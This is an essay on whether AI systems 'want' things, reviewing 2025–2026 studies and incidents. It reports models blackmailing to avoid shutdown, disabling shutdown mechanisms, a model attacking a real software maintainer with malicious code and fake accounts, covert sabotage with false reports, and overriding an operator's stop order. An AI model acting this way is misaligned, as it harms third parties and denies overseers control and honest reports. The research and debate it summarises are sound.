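In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of sixteen leading models working as agents at fictional companies. Felton (2026), in *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil*, describes the best-known scenario. The model controlled an email account and learned from the messages that an engineer was having an affair and was going to shut it down at five o'clock. The researchers had assigned it the goal of American competitiveness, and the shutdown conflicted with that goal. Nobody asked the models to resist, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The Next Web (2026) gives rates of 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

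These figures come from a scenario the researchers built to leave the models few alternatives. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that if a model planned to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying the executive was on a plane and out of reach. They kept closing off options this way because Lynch wanted the demonstration to be as shocking as possible, to educate people about the risks. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would behave like this in ordinary use, but better evidence that the models would find another route if the first was blocked.

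Variations on the scenario provide more evidence about what set the target. VentureBeat reports that either a conflict with the company's new direction or a threat to the model was enough on its own to produce harmful behaviour. In one variation, the researchers told models only that a newer and better model with the same objectives would replace them, and models still resorted to blackmail. That is hard to explain as steering toward the assigned goal, since a better successor would presumably serve that goal better. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others doubted the replacement's real intentions, in which case blackmail could still serve the assigned goal. The models also still had goals in this variation, so it doesn't establish what a model would protect if nobody had given it anything to do.

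The models also differed greatly. In the study's most extreme scenario, where an executive's life was at stake, DeepSeek-R1 chose the lethal course in 94 percent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute. So the ability to hold a goal and read an email isn't enough to make a model resist. LawAI thinks the transcripts show something like the guilty mind of criminal law. It says this doesn't imply "true" intentions or experience, only that the behaviour is best understood as a response to the threat and the incentives it creates. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and it predicts what the models did rather well, but it would work just as well on a model portraying a character with a goal.

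Anthropic's researchers later favoured an explanation of that kind. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the safety training of the Claude 4 models had accidentally encouraged blackmail, or whether the behaviour had spread from their training on other tasks. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. When the model acted as an agent, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Much of the science fiction in that text is about AI systems that behave badly.

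The researchers' most telling evidence is that in a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was called something other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. A goal that belonged to the model shouldn't depend on what a story calls it, but the behavior of a character it was playing easily could. The researchers also trained an experimental model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them specifically about blackmail. Felton reports that its rate of sabotage fell from over 65 percent to around 45. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19.

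So in the variation with the like-minded successor, the model may be continuing a familiar plot. If so, training would have supplied the target by accident, and the behavior would be no less dangerous to the people it affected. But the target would still fall short of a goal that the model defends across situations.

The retraining experiments bear more directly on step 2, the claim that training doesn't reliably fix a system's goals. When Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about ten thousand examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios, its average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 percent to 15. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3 percent. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and afterwards it hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it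 misbehaved far more often than later models did. So developers could change a model's behavior, but a good test result was a poor guide to how much they had changed it.

### Shutdown and an ambiguous order

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler set of tests without the office scenario. It gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and went on with the problems. Palisade's paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports rates of up to 97 percent in some conditions, even though the models had instructions not to interfere.

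Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions conflicted, since the model had orders both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model treated the maths as its main job. When they made it explicit that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

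This is close to the check Christiano proposed in 2023, which was to ask the same system for something else. The models steered toward a target that people had assigned, and the steering changed when people clarified the assignment. It also resembles the coffee planner, which left its switch alone once its score included a large enough penalty for blocking it. Palisade's later results are more mixed. Some models continued to resist, depending on how firmly the instruction was worded and whether the prompt evoked self-preservation. Oddly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, where operators usually put their standing orders. If the models had a persistent goal of survival, we would expect them to resist under the clearer wording too. These results look more like confusion over which instruction counts, although that confusion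 could still stop a shutdown from working when it is needed.

### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, a model went after a target that no researcher had set up. This matters because critics could say that researchers had scripted the scenarios in all the earlier tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used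 fake accounts to press the maintainer, a volunteer unconnected to the test, to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

People had set the protected data as the target, but the model chose its own route after the intended one failed. Samuel's old answer was that a machine's intentions are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. That explains little here, because nobody supplied a rule that led from the simulated network to a stranger's software project.

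*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

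With about four such additions, the model more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The additions did not change what it did, and even with sixteen it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly said not to attack, the model continued in only three of 25 runs.

So information about harm had no visible effect on the model's choice, but an order had a large effect. Pinker's dam controller, which could know that the engineers didn't want the town flooded and open the gates anyway, is therefore a fair description of at least one existing system. When its instructions plainly changed, the model changed course in 22 of 25 runs and persisted in the other three. It was mostly retargetable, though few people would want a tool that ignored a prohibition about one time in eight. The test may slightly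 understate how well the model obeys limits, since operators normally state them in the prompt and this one appeared in a summary of earlier work.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that Mythos 5 knew it would hurt someone and attacked regardless. As Shkolnikov points out in a different context, a question put to a language model becomes part of its input and changes its internal state, so the answer doesn't establish what that state was before the question. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, which suggests that in many of them the issue never came up. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap between answer and action when asked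 simply whether the maintainer was real. The researchers suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, its reasoning favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although any human who used such an assistant might have the same file. The researchers identified fifteen types of plainly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models used these arguments less, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on.

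Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation is probably to complete the assigned task, though they admit that their evidence about causes is indirect. Without the mental word, the claim is that the system's conclusions shift toward those that let it continue. This shift complicates the functionalist test for desire, in which an observer varies a system's beliefs while holding its desires fixed, because here the belief seems to depend partly on what the system is steering toward.

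### One model or many?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting from a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at the reasons models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
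| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The right-hand column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable system with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Opus 5 usually stopped because the attack was outside its task. Anthropic's replays of the original incident also found large differences between models. When restarted from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks,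 targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but nobody can be sure why. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) in only 2 percent of runs. The later models did so far more often, so they may be better behaved or better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's attack is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 percent of runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have treated the attack as part of a game, although the attack was still outside its task.

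Across these scenarios, the most plausible candidate for a persistent goal is the general one of finishing whatever task people assign. Mythos 5 pursued it across many different challenges and despite many obstacles, with little regard for who else was affected. Training that rewards completed tasks could easily produce such a goal. But the same behaviour also fits a more modest description, that the model gives great weight to the current instruction and too little to unstated limits. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic took roughly this view of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describing it as goal-directed but not obedient enough.

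The two descriptions predict different behaviour when an operator withdraws the task halfway through. A system that gives too little weight to limits should drop the job and take up the next one, while a system whose goal is to finish should find reasons to go on. The result with the explicit prohibition favours the first description in most runs, though the second may explain the three exceptions.

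### When a model overrules its operator

Some tests examine whether models act against their instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cast models as the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. One planned experiment would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The project lead had overruled the agent's objections and told it that the decision was final. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it arranged for the experiment to have no effect, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

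The eleven other models intervened secretly only once in total, but many of them intervened openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put the experiment on hold or changed something without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

Here the behaviour persisted after an instruction to the contrary, which makes this better evidence of a goal operators can't reset than anything in Apollo's test. But the target may have come from the chat history, where the researchers had written objections under the model's own name, so a model that stayed in character would have had a reason to resist. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that the scenario might be a test. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that produced bad behaviour, partly by adjusting them against Gemini itself, so they warn against ranking models by these rates. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk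 and colleagues, 2026) looked for research sabotage in four models and confirmed none, though it found frequent refusals.

In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the model's goal doesn't seem to come from the script. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a company founder who was misleading his investors. In one run it first helped him, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed information to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. Nobody in the story had told it to protect investors, so that goal most likely came from training. Many people would approve of the goal, but persistence is the same property whether a goal is good or bad, and an operator who wanted to stop the model, for whatever reason, could not.

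### Can anyone measure a goal?

All of this evidence depends on inferring a goal from complicated behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task. They showed GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a grid written out as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They varied the grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from no walls to a full maze, and compared each move with the best one available.

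The model made more mistakes as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and finish, didn't significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. It could also use a means to an end. When a locked door was in the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

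In a further test, the grid had a key but no door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward it. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than on an identical grid with no key (71.4 percent against 75.5). Thorstad had dismissed the agent that hoarded keys and ignored chests as an example from very simple systems. A language model shows a faint version of the same tendency to pursue something that usually helps, even though it has an explicit goal and understands the words, but the tendency is far too weak to replace the assigned goal.

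Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, along with plans several moves long, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with them. This is some evidence for the third sense of "want", in which a system uses a model of its surroundings to choose what to do. It isn't conclusive, because, as Sion (2026) emphasises in *Before the Choice*, information that a probe can read need not influence anything. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the internal state and watching the behaviour. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this for beliefs in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. By strengthening a model's internal representation of one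 of two competing answers, they steered its final answer with a success rate of 67 to 85 percent. A comparable experiment on goals would help the danger argument more than another transcript of a model behaving alarmingly.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any programme for measuring goal-directedness can succeed. They start from a popular definition, on which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that its behaviour is well predicted by the hypothesis that it is optimising for that goal. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No move is better than any other, so determined searching and aimless wandering score the same. If there is a second mouse, an observer has to work out whether the first is heading the wrong way by mistake or as a bluff, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.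 They also ask how finely to describe a goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness is only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be considered objective.

The missing cheese is mainly a problem for one definition, and observers can often solve it by putting cheese in the maze. The point about fine distinctions is harder to answer. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within its limits" lead to the same actions nearly all the time, so years of good behaviour might not show which goal a system has. The AISI incident was informative because the two goals happened to lead to different actions there. Still, the danger argument needs predictions about what the system will do when an operator intervenes, not a single correct description of its goal, and those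 predictions can be right or wrong whichever description one prefers.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and co-authors at AISI, criticises the research on "scheming", in which models secretly pursue aims their operators don't share. It compares this research to 1970s studies that credited chimpanzees with sign language, in which excited researchers made too much of a few striking anecdotes. Transformer quotes the co-authors' complaints that many scheming studies "lack hypotheses and control conditions" and that people often exaggerate what the results show.

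This criticism is fair of much of the work from 2024 and 2025. In the shutdown tests, a control condition changed what the results meant, because clarifying one instruction made the apparent self-preservation vanish. But poor controls only leave the question open. In a 2026 investigation from the same institute, Järviniemi and colleagues met several of the demands. They stated a hypothesis, varied the information in steps and compared models on many scenarios. They acknowledge that they still rely heavily on what models write about themselves, and all their evidence comes from hacking challenges.

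### Soares's prediction three years on

In 2023 Soares claimed that language models' poor performance on long tasks and their apparent lack of wants were more or less a single fact. Their performance on long tasks has since improved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the figure is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

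As AI systems have become able to do longer tasks, they have also come to want more, in Soares's behaviourist sense. Systems that can do a day's skilled work recover from failed attempts and look for new routes, and Mythos 5 did this much more than anyone intended. The prediction that wanting would grow with task length could have failed if someone had built a system that managed day-long tasks by following a fixed plan, but nobody seems to have done so. Still, the definition almost guarantees that long tasks involve steering, so the prediction's success is less impressive than a riskier forecast's would be.

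Soares's second claim, that a capable system's targets need not be those that people chose, was the risky one. The Apollo test, the shutdown tests and the grid world don't support it, because in each the models were mainly steering toward a target someone had just assigned. The variation in which models resisted a like-minded successor gives it some support, as does the agent that warned the investors. The strongest support comes from Mythos 5's apparent drive to finish the job, which is the kind of tendency Soares expected, one that accompanied success in training and then went beyond what the trainers intended. None of these findings shows a system pursuing its own project when it had no task, or protecting a goal from one day to the next.

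Christiano's rival view has also held up well. The models that can work for 27 hours will work on nearly anything, and an operator can give them a new target by typing a sentence. But the METR figure comes largely from software tasks with checkable answers, and the projects Soares had in mind would take people months or years. Tests that last a few hours could easily miss a goal that becomes apparent only in projects that long.

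Both sides saw readable reasoning as a safeguard, but one development since 2023 should worry them. Mythos 5 reasoned in the open. However, Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident involving the same model, in which the company's own monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

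## Is anything lost when the mental words are removed?

One can describe everything Mythos 5 did in the AISI test without saying that it wanted anything. That description is duller than the usual one, and the five steps of the danger argument are also duller in their functional wording. The dullness need not be a flaw, because removing a word can make an argument less persuasive without changing whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

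In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the crew of a spacecraft decide to disconnect their computer, HAL 9000, after it makes an error, and HAL kills crew members by cutting off their oxygen and disabling the hibernation systems. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that people who expect real machines to resist disconnection treat them too much like evolved organisms. HAL's fear makes the scene memorable, but the crew members would also have died if a program without fear had ranked killing them as the plan most likely to complete the mission. The article bases its optimism on the claim that properly designed systems have conditional, externally controlled goals. That claim concerns who sets the goals, and it would matter just as much for a machine that could feel fear.

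In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao thinks that the special fear of AI is almost entirely a projection of human traits. Rao shares the ordinary fears about technology, including that nuclear weapons could end the world, but counts these as engineering risks. On this view, fearing AI in some further way makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine and its experience is a heightened version of ours.

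Carlsmith's contrast between nuclear contamination and a system that works against the clean-up doesn't depend on whether the system has experiences. A planner whose model includes the cleaners may choose different actions because of them, whereas contamination doesn't adjust its spread to their plans. Rao jokes that a printed bus timetable thinks a thousand moves ahead, and so is "smarter" than anyone who can't memorise it. This is a fair warning against measuring minds by counting moves, but a planner can look for another route when a road closes, which a printed timetable can't do. Rao is probably right that much of the dread comes from picturing a superhuman mind. The functional wording removes that dread, but it still describes why ordinary precautions are harder to apply to such a system, which may change its actions in response to them.

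### What readers add to "wants"

People who hear that a machine wants something tend to infer much more about it. The danger argument uses only some of these inferences.

| What a reader may infer | Does the functional wording support it? | Does the danger argument use it? |
|---|---|---|
| It resents the people who control it | No | No |
| It enjoys having power | No | No, power is only a means |
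| It values survival for its own sake | No | No |
| It has a single, unified self | No, only that its actions track one outcome | Only the tracking |
| It will persist whatever anyone does | Only across the changes specified | Yes, as far as resisting people who try to stop it |
| Its goal is its own, not its operators' | No | Yes, by way of step 2 |
| It will eventually tire, or feel that it has enough | No | No |

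The argument for AI danger doesn't require an AI that feels resentment, enjoys anything or loves life, but it does require one that persistently pursues a target its operators did not choose. Saying that an AI "wants" something seems to imply both the persistence and the unchosen target without any argument for them, because people's wants often last and are usually their own. The word can also make readers less worried than they should be, because people who want power usually want sleep and company as well, and an AI might not.

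The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes close to charging proponents with equivocation on "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, he says the word covers two very different things. In his view, evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and are tied to a coherent sense of self and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, whereas the goals of digital systems are narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. He says that nearly all stories of AI domination tacitly attribute the evolved kind of goal to AI.

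But a system can have some of the features Boudry groups together without having the others. Step 4 needs a target that holds across contexts and that people can't easily change. It doesn't need a sense of self, and it derives self-preservation instead of assuming it. The argument is about a system with such a target and no sense of self, which would fit neither of Boudry's descriptions. He can still doubt that anyone will build one. He observes that today's models will do nothing indefinitely if nobody asks them anything. That is true of a model on its own, but a scaffold can keep prompting the model for as long as its operators leave it running.

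A related dispute is whether an advanced AI would be a single agent. Séb Krier of Google criticised a scenario by the AI Futures Project for assuming that advanced AI must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry points out that this doesn't address Krier's objection, which was about whether any one system's drives are coherent enough to make it a single agent. He cites Eric Drexler, who notes that a single "system" may consist of dozens of models, each called up briefly for one task. The functional wording of step 1 makes this dispute easier to settle. If a system's parts still converge on the same outcome after someone blocks the usual route, the system meets that requirement of step 1, however loosely the parts fit together.

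### Can survival be a mere means?

Hinton argued that a machine would derive the goal of surviving from whatever goals people gave it. Ezequiel Di Paolo's enactive approach, which traces thinking back to what living things do to stay alive, rules this out. Quanta Magazine explains the approach using the example of a cell. The cell's metabolism makes the cell's own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process autopoiesis. In 2005 Di Paolo noticed a tension in the process. The cell has to let in matter and energy to keep making itself, but it also has to close itself off to remain a distinct thing. It regulates what crosses the membrane according to its own condition, and so some things become good for it and others bad.

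Thompson (2011) gives the example of bacteria that swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and more of it is better than less. Following Di Paolo, he adds that self-production alone doesn't explain this, because the bacterium must also register whether its conditions are improving or worsening and respond.

A language model's network stays intact however badly it answers. Di Paolo says that a system that really cared would not put completing someone's task ahead of its own existence. Quanta Magazine's essay concludes that self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal.

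That conclusion confuses caring about something with preserving it. An ambulance crew keeps the ambulance fuelled and serviced because patients need it, even though the ambulance itself doesn't care. The coffee planner treats its own hardware the same way, as equipment the job requires. An enactivist may reasonably refuse to call this self-preservation, but the planner still blocks its off switch. Even if Di Paolo is right that only precarious, self-maintaining systems care about existing, it doesn't follow that other systems will let people switch them off.

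The two kinds of system should nevertheless behave differently. A planner that protects itself only as a means to complete a task will sacrifice itself when that serves the task better, and will stop protecting itself once the task is done. It also responds only to threats that its model contains, whereas almost everything an organism does affects whether it stays alive. An enactivist could therefore argue that a machine's efforts to protect itself will always be too patchy to threaten anyone. Yann LeCun argued similarly in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others.

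In the coffee example, however, a subgoal has no fixed strength. Blocking the switch was worth far more over five days than over one. Dominating other orangutans may be worth very little to an animal that lives mostly alone. The question is then how often self-protection is worthwhile, which does not depend on feelings. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the exchange realised they should have been debating the probability that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and some beliefs about what the agent's objective might be.

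Researchers have also put language models in a simulated world where they can die. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes trials in which two agents were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. None of the other five models attacked under either prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. The percentages are multiples of a sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials. In a separate test, several models became far less likely to carry out a task when it put their simulated lives at risk.

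A system with no metabolism can attack a neighbour for energy, and one agent's explanation was that it had to act to preserve its existence. Di Paolo could answer that calling the situation a game didn't change the energy supply, and that a creature with a real stake in the outcome wouldn't be so easily talked out of fighting for it. That seems right about caring, but the neighbour was attacked whether or not its attacker cared.

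Imitation may explain such behaviour better than either a core goal or a derived one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that training text is full of characters who talk about themselves, so a model prompted with humanlike dialogue may well play a character with a survival instinct. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training passages had most affected particular outputs of an early AI assistant. When the assistant talked like a machine that didn't want to be shut down, the most influential passages were largely science fiction about lifelike AI, often with a desire for self-preservation. In one case, the behaviour seemed to come from a passage about a human being's survival instinct.

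### McShea's bear

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argues in *Machine wanting* (2013) that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. On his view, a machine that ran on pure logic would never want, prefer or care about anything. In *Teleology*, a page on his website, he imagines a purely logical being in the woods as a bear charges. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but it does nothing, because no concern for its own existence follows from those facts. McShea takes the idea from the philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions.

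The coffee planner would be in the same position without its scoring rule. It would still predict that someone may switch it off and that the coffee would then not arrive, but it would have no basis for choosing one plan over another. With the rule restored, it blocks the switch. McShea is right that prediction alone doesn't produce action, and people who defend the orthogonality thesis say much the same. But the planner isn't a pure-logic machine, because its designers gave it a scoring rule that it didn't deduce from anything. The score needn't be felt to guide the planner's choice as fear guides a hiker's.

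McShea thinks things without feelings can have goals. On his theory, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that keeps steering it back on course. A homing torpedo, for example, moves in the field of sound from its target ship. He suggests human wanting may have the same structure. On the way to post a letter, he picks up the newspaper, takes a phone call and drives around a closed road, and each time the want brings him back to his errand. He allows that ordinary computers might be able to simulate this, though he suspects a new kind of hardware would do it better. McShea and Babcock have since challenged the sharp division between systems that can intend, seek or prefer and systems that can't.

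His account also explains why wants are hard to change. People can't usually drop a want by deciding to, he thinks, because the want is larger than the thinking it directs and changes more slowly. Unlike a target stored as a sentence in a scaffold, a tendency that training has spread through a network's weights is somewhat like this. It is present at every step, and nothing the model writes in a conversation alters the weights. This doesn't show that the tendency is a want, but it does suggest that operators should expect more trouble resetting it than resetting a target in a scaffold.

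### What "just role-playing" leaves open

Melanie Mitchell doesn't believe that chatbots want to survive, but she conceded to Quanta Magazine that a chatbot with control of someone's money could do catastrophic harm while only playing a role. She worries that people overestimate these systems and trust them with things they shouldn't.

Boudry also grants that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough, and that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill. He still denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense, which requires a deceiver with something to gain. A moth knows nothing about its deceptive markings, but the genes behind them spread when the markings fool birds, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools people. His account of the moth explains where the markings came from, but a bird would miss its meal even if an entomologist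 had painted them on.

These concessions weaken the charge of equivocation. If a system can do catastrophic harm while merely playing a part, an argument can predict that harm without relying on the felt sense of "want". But in conceding this, Mitchell hasn't accepted the danger argument. Emptying a bank account is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and people can revoke a machine's access to an account unless the machine stops them.

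The critics' phrase "only playing a role" is itself ambiguous. It may mean that nobody feels what the character would feel, or that the behaviour will stop when the script changes. Only the second is reassuring, and it doesn't follow from the first. A human actor stops when the play ends because he has a life outside it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* denies that a dialogue agent has any agenda of its own behind its characters: "There is just a dialogue agent role-playing such an entity." If so, there may also be nobody behind the character to stop the behaviour.

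The same paper reports an earlier finding that some kinds of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. It focuses on models without such training, and calls the training's effect on the role-play picture unclear. If training led a model to play the same role in every conversation, operators would find it very hard to distinguish that role from a persistent goal. To tell them apart, they would have to change the script and see how the model behaved.

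### One standard for people and machines

Some critics argue that a machine doesn't want anything by describing it at a low level. A chess engine doesn't want to win, they say, because it only searches for moves with high scores. By the same reasoning, a person doesn't want lunch, because the brain only produces signals that tend to move the body towards food. If such a description rules out wanting, nobody wants anything, so a critic who thinks people do want things has to name something that people have and the machine lacks.

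Human wants are themselves an unclear standard for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that philosophers disagree about whether wanting a drink of water is the same state of mind as preferring mangoes to peaches, craving gin, or having world conquest as a goal.

Di Paolo can meet the demand for consistency because he applies one criterion to people, bacteria and language models, and only the language models fail it. Someone who says that wanting requires conscious experience can also be consistent, but then has to explain what experience adds to predictions of behaviour. The consistency reply therefore works only against critics who describe machines by their mechanisms and people by their purposes, and it doesn't show that machines want things.

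The same rule applies to people who use "want" broadly. *The Road to Wanting*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a thermostat's behaviour as a little bit like wanting, though only as a first step, and adds that thermostat-like processes appear throughout biochemistry. A woman on a hot train sweats, which keeps her temperature in range, but she doesn't want to sweat and would probably prefer not to. If this kind of regulation doesn't count as wanting in her, finding it in a machine is not much evidence that the machine wants something.

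### The selfish gene

Biologists and philosophers argued over a similar word after Richard Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in *Gene-juggling* (1979) that genes can't be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous, elephants abstract or biscuits teleological". In his reply, *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981), Dawkins said he had defined the word by behaviour. An entity is altruistic if its behaviour raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if its behaviour has the opposite effect. By this definition, an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared nearby saplings from harmful shade.

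Dawkins used the metaphor of the selfish gene to explain why mothers care for their young. Infants whose mothers care for them tend to survive, while neglected infants tend to die. Because infants inherit their mothers' genes, genes for care become more common in the gene pool. This explanation doesn't use the word "selfish" and wouldn't be better if it did.

Dawkins applied the same reasoning to large fish that let smaller fish clean parasites from their mouths and then don't eat them. The large fish benefits from being able to return to the same cleaner, but the biologist calculates that benefit and the fish needn't know about it. It needn't remember past favours either, because both fish keep to the same place. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* defends him and finds no grounds for thinking that the book's central message was about anyone's emotional nature.

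Midgley's better point was that a scientific model is a metaphor that someone has "carefully pruned". Biologists who speak of a mechanism, for example, have dropped the idea that a mechanism needs an inventor. Whoever proposes a model should say which implications of the metaphor are safe and avoid the others, even when using them would improve the style. For "selfish", the implication to drop is conscious motive, and she argued that the step from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish" depends on it.

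Dawkins said that he had never made that inference and that he disapproved of egoism. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for losing her temper but quoted him as writing that a human society based on the gene's law of universal selfishness would be very nasty, and that deploring something doesn't stop it being true. This is awkward for Dawkins because it is easy to read as a claim about people.

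Each of them seems to have been right about different passages. The account of maternal care still holds when "selfish" is replaced with non-mental terms, but a conclusion about human character would lose its support. The steps of the danger argument can be sorted the same way, by whether they still hold when "want" is replaced.

Midgley also thought that redefining an everyday word and repeating the definition now and then is not enough, because the habit of reading it in the old sense is too strong. She advised writers to avoid emotive uses, to keep the word away from companions such as "ruthless", to add cooler near-synonyms, and above all to leave it out of the title. When Dawkins compared "selfish" to the "charm" of quarks, she answered that nobody could understand physicists' sentences about charm in the everyday sense, while remarks about selfish genes sound familiar in that sense.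 "Want" has the same problem when applied to AI, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* goes against her advice about titles.

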